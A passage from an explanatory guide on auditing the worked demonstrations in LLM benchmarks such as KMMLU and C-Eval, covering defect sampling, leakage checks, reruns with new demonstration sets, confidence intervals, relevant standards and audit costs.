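If 5% of items are defective, the probability that a random sample of 60 contains no defects is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A clean sample of 60 therefore puts the defect rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. One defect in the sample raises this limit to 7.7%, and three raise it to 12.4%.

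The calculation assumes that the graders notice every defect. If they catch only 80% of the planted errors, the limit for a clean sample rises from 5% to about 6%. The sample must also be random, which rules out the examples printed in a paper, because the builders presumably chose good ones.

Sampling saves little time on a set as small as KMMLU's. Even if a sample of 60 rationales has no defects, nine of the full 225 could still be defective, possibly in nine different subjects out of 45. Grading the other 165 would take one person about 28 hours at ten minutes each and would remove the uncertainty from sampling.

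A high defect rate doesn't necessarily make the scores wrong, since models tolerate a few bad examples well. The reruns show whether the defects affect the scores. A high defect rate is a stronger reason not to use the rationales as training data or as reference solutions for students.

### Checking for leakage

The auditor then checks each subject's demonstrations against its test questions, using the text matching and similarity search described earlier.

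With KMMLU, the auditor can drop any test questions that a demonstration gives away and recalculate every model's score. C-Eval's scoring website holds the answers, so an outsider can't easily drop individual questions from a score. Replacing the demonstration and submitting new predictions is simpler.

The release date of the demonstrations helps an auditor check for leakage through training data, because models whose training data ended before that date can't have learned from the published files. If only newer models do unusually well, the auditor should also test them on recent exams.

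### Rerunning the scores

Testing a model with only one set of demonstrations doesn't show how much its score depends on the choice of demonstrations. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) measured this for PaLM-540B, a large Google model, in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*. They kept the four to six questions in each prompt the same and replaced one human-written rationale with a model-written one. On four language tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, accuracy varied substantially with the rationale. The model-written rationales often did better than the human ones.

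Current models are probably less sensitive, but an auditor can measure this instead of assuming it. An auditor could also get new rationales easily with the method of Wang and colleagues. They left out one question, used the remaining demonstrations to prompt the model for up to 1,024 rationales for it, and kept those that ended in the official answer.

Reruns that change only the rationales measure the effect of the rationales alone. To measure the effect of the whole demonstration set, the auditor should also change the questions, and preferably use a different drafting model for each set. KMMLU's training set has plenty of spare questions, though the auditor must first remove any that overlap with the test set. C-Eval's validation split has about 26 questions per subject, with public answers.

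The auditor should also run each model zero-shot. Here are invented results for three models, with the published demonstrations as set 1:

| | Zero-shot | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Mean of sets | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.9% | 82.4% | 81.0% | 81.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 1.8 |
| Model B | 81.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 80.9% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 0.8 |
| Model C | 76.0% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 76.9% | 75.9% | 76.1% | 1.5 |

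The spread is the highest of the four few-shot scores minus the lowest. The order of models A and B is unresolved. A leads by 1.3 points with the published demonstrations, which would put it first on a leaderboard, but B leads with sets 2 and 4 and in the zero-shot test. Model C comes last every time.

The auditor can put an interval around the average lead. A's leads over B are 1.3, −0.7, 0.7 and −0.9 points. They average 0.1 and have a standard deviation of 1.07. With four sets, the 95% interval is:

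0.1 ± 3.18 × 1.07 / √4 = 0.1 ± 1.7

The multiplier 3.18 comes from the *t* distribution, which allows for the small number of sets. A's true average lead over B could therefore be from −1.6 to 1.8 points. A's lead over C averages 5.3 points, with an interval from 4.1 to 6.5. Using eight sets with the same variation would reduce the margin of error on A's lead over B from 1.7 points to 0.9.

A stable order doesn't prove a real difference either. If two models were equally good, one of them would still lead in all four sets 12.5% of the time by luck. The sets also share the same test questions, so the interval doesn't include the variation that would come from choosing different questions. In C-Eval, the order of two models changed between splits. With answer-only demonstrations, ChatGPT led Claude-v1.3 by 54.4% to 54.2% on the test split, but Claude led by 55.5% to 53.5% on the 1,346 validation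 questions, so neither lead is strong evidence that one model is better.

AI 800-3, a report from the American standards institute NIST, demonstrates a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and splits the variation in scores into its sources. The report applies it to results from 22 models on three benchmarks. An auditor with enough reruns could include the demonstration set as one of those sources.

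### Reporting the results

The report should give every score, not just the averages, along with the model versions, the demonstration sets, the excluded questions and the graders' verdicts. The auditor should decide beforehand how many sets to use and what counts as a defect. Otherwise they may be tempted to keep adding sets until the ranking looks settled.

The findings should also go to the benchmark's builders, who can correct it. During KMMLU's six-month public trial, users reported five issues, and Son and colleagues changed 741 questions as a result. Scores from before and after such a correction aren't strictly comparable, so the report should state which version of the benchmark was used.

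Licences may limit what an auditor can publish. KMMLU's prompts and demonstrations have a permissive licence, so an auditor can share corrected rationales. But the dataset's licence forbids distributing altered versions, so for faulty test questions it is safer to publish each one's position in the file and a description of the error.

### What general standards cover

General benchmark standards cover much of this audit but hardly address the demonstrations. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. The reviewers also recorded whether testing involved few-shot prompting (79 cases did and 214 did not), but not who or what had written the examples.

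Several items on the resulting checklist are useful for this audit. Builders should check the quality of all test questions, particularly generated ones, test the programs that extract answers from a model's output, look for contamination, and report uncertainty for the main scores. But no item covers where the demonstrations came from, whether the drafting model saw the answer key, or how scores change with a different set of demonstrations.

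Bean and colleagues illustrate the checklist with GSM8K but don't mention demonstrations, although testers have often used the benchmark with the eight worked examples by Wei and colleagues. The omission is understandable, because those examples came from later researchers, not the original benchmark. It also shows how demonstrations can go unchecked, because the people who check the benchmark may regard them as part of the testing setup, while the people who run the test take them as given.

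Guidance for testers has a similar gap. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends inspecting test questions by hand where possible and documenting any change in procedure between runs, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The advice on documentation suits reruns with new demonstrations well. But the document doesn't cover building a benchmark, which is when most demonstrations get written.

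The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that prompts can differ if the aim is to find out the most each model can do. An auditor rerunning the benchmark to check a published ranking should give every model the same demonstrations. Someone measuring a model's best performance can choose the prompt that suits it, but shouldn't then compare the result with another model's score on a standard prompt.

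The network's guidance builds on a draft of voluntary practices, which the American institute opened for comment until 31 March 2026 in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *BetterBench* (2024) also provides a checklist for builders, but describes it as a minimum that doesn't guarantee a good benchmark. It asks builders not to game the checklist, for example by updating the date of their last code check without checking the code. Reviewers could similarly sign off rationales they haven't read, which is another reason to record the time they spend.

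Filling in a checklist also requires judgement. When two of Bean and colleagues' experts coded the same 46 papers, they agreed on 68.1% of the entries on average. So two people should fill in the record list separately, especially where the choice is between "partly reported" and "not reported".

The general standards also cover whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Even if KMMLU had flawless demonstrations and stable scores, a high score would not show that a model can safely inspect a gas installation.

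### The cost and a minimum version

A reasonable objection to a full audit is that it takes longer than making the demonstrations did. In the earlier example, drafting and reviewing 225 demonstrations took 105 hours. At ten minutes per question, two people need a combined 75 hours to solve and grade all of them, and one person needs 50 hours to re-solve 300 test questions. Reading the closest matches for leakage takes another 11 hours. Reviewing three new demonstration sets as carefully as the original would add 315 hours, bringing the total to about 450.

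Most of this work is avoidable. The new sets are only needed to measure how much scores vary, so checking them against the answer key is usually enough. This reduces the total to 136 hours, which is still more than the original work took. But only one team needs to do the audit, even if many people rely on the benchmark.

Running the models also costs money. Hong and colleagues spent about $4,000 running commercial models on their two Korean benchmarks, which have 5,409 questions in total. They list results for ten such models, so the average was roughly $400 each. At that rate, running three models zero-shot and with each of four demonstration sets would cost about $6,000 for 5,409 questions, or $1,500 for a test the size of C-Eval's validation split. Demonstrations make the prompts longer, so the actual cost would be somewhat higher.

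Bean and colleagues accept that some checks may be too expensive, and recommend that builders explain each item they skip. An auditor can do the same with a smaller version:

| Step | Minimum | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Fill in the record list from the paper and the repository | 2 hours |
| Re-solving and grading | Solve 60 random demonstration questions, then grade their rationales | 10 hours |
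| Leakage | Read the closest test question for each of 225 demonstrations | 4 hours |
| Reruns | Test each model zero-shot, with the published set and with one new set, on 1,000 random questions | Setup and model fees |

The audit takes one person about two working days, plus the reruns. It can reveal a high defect rate or a large effect of the demonstrations, but not a small one. If 14% of a model's answers change between prompts, as in the maths experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the difference between two runs of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points. An effect of less than about 2.4 points could easily be chance, so the audit can check a ten-point lead but not a one-point lead.

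The audit can be smaller still if the decision depends on a single subject. A company that wants a model for tax questions can have a tax accountant check the five tax demonstrations in under an hour and spend the rest of the time on the tax test questions. If the company is comparing only instruction-tuned models, it can use zero-shot scores and skip the demonstrations, but it still has to check the questions and the answer key.
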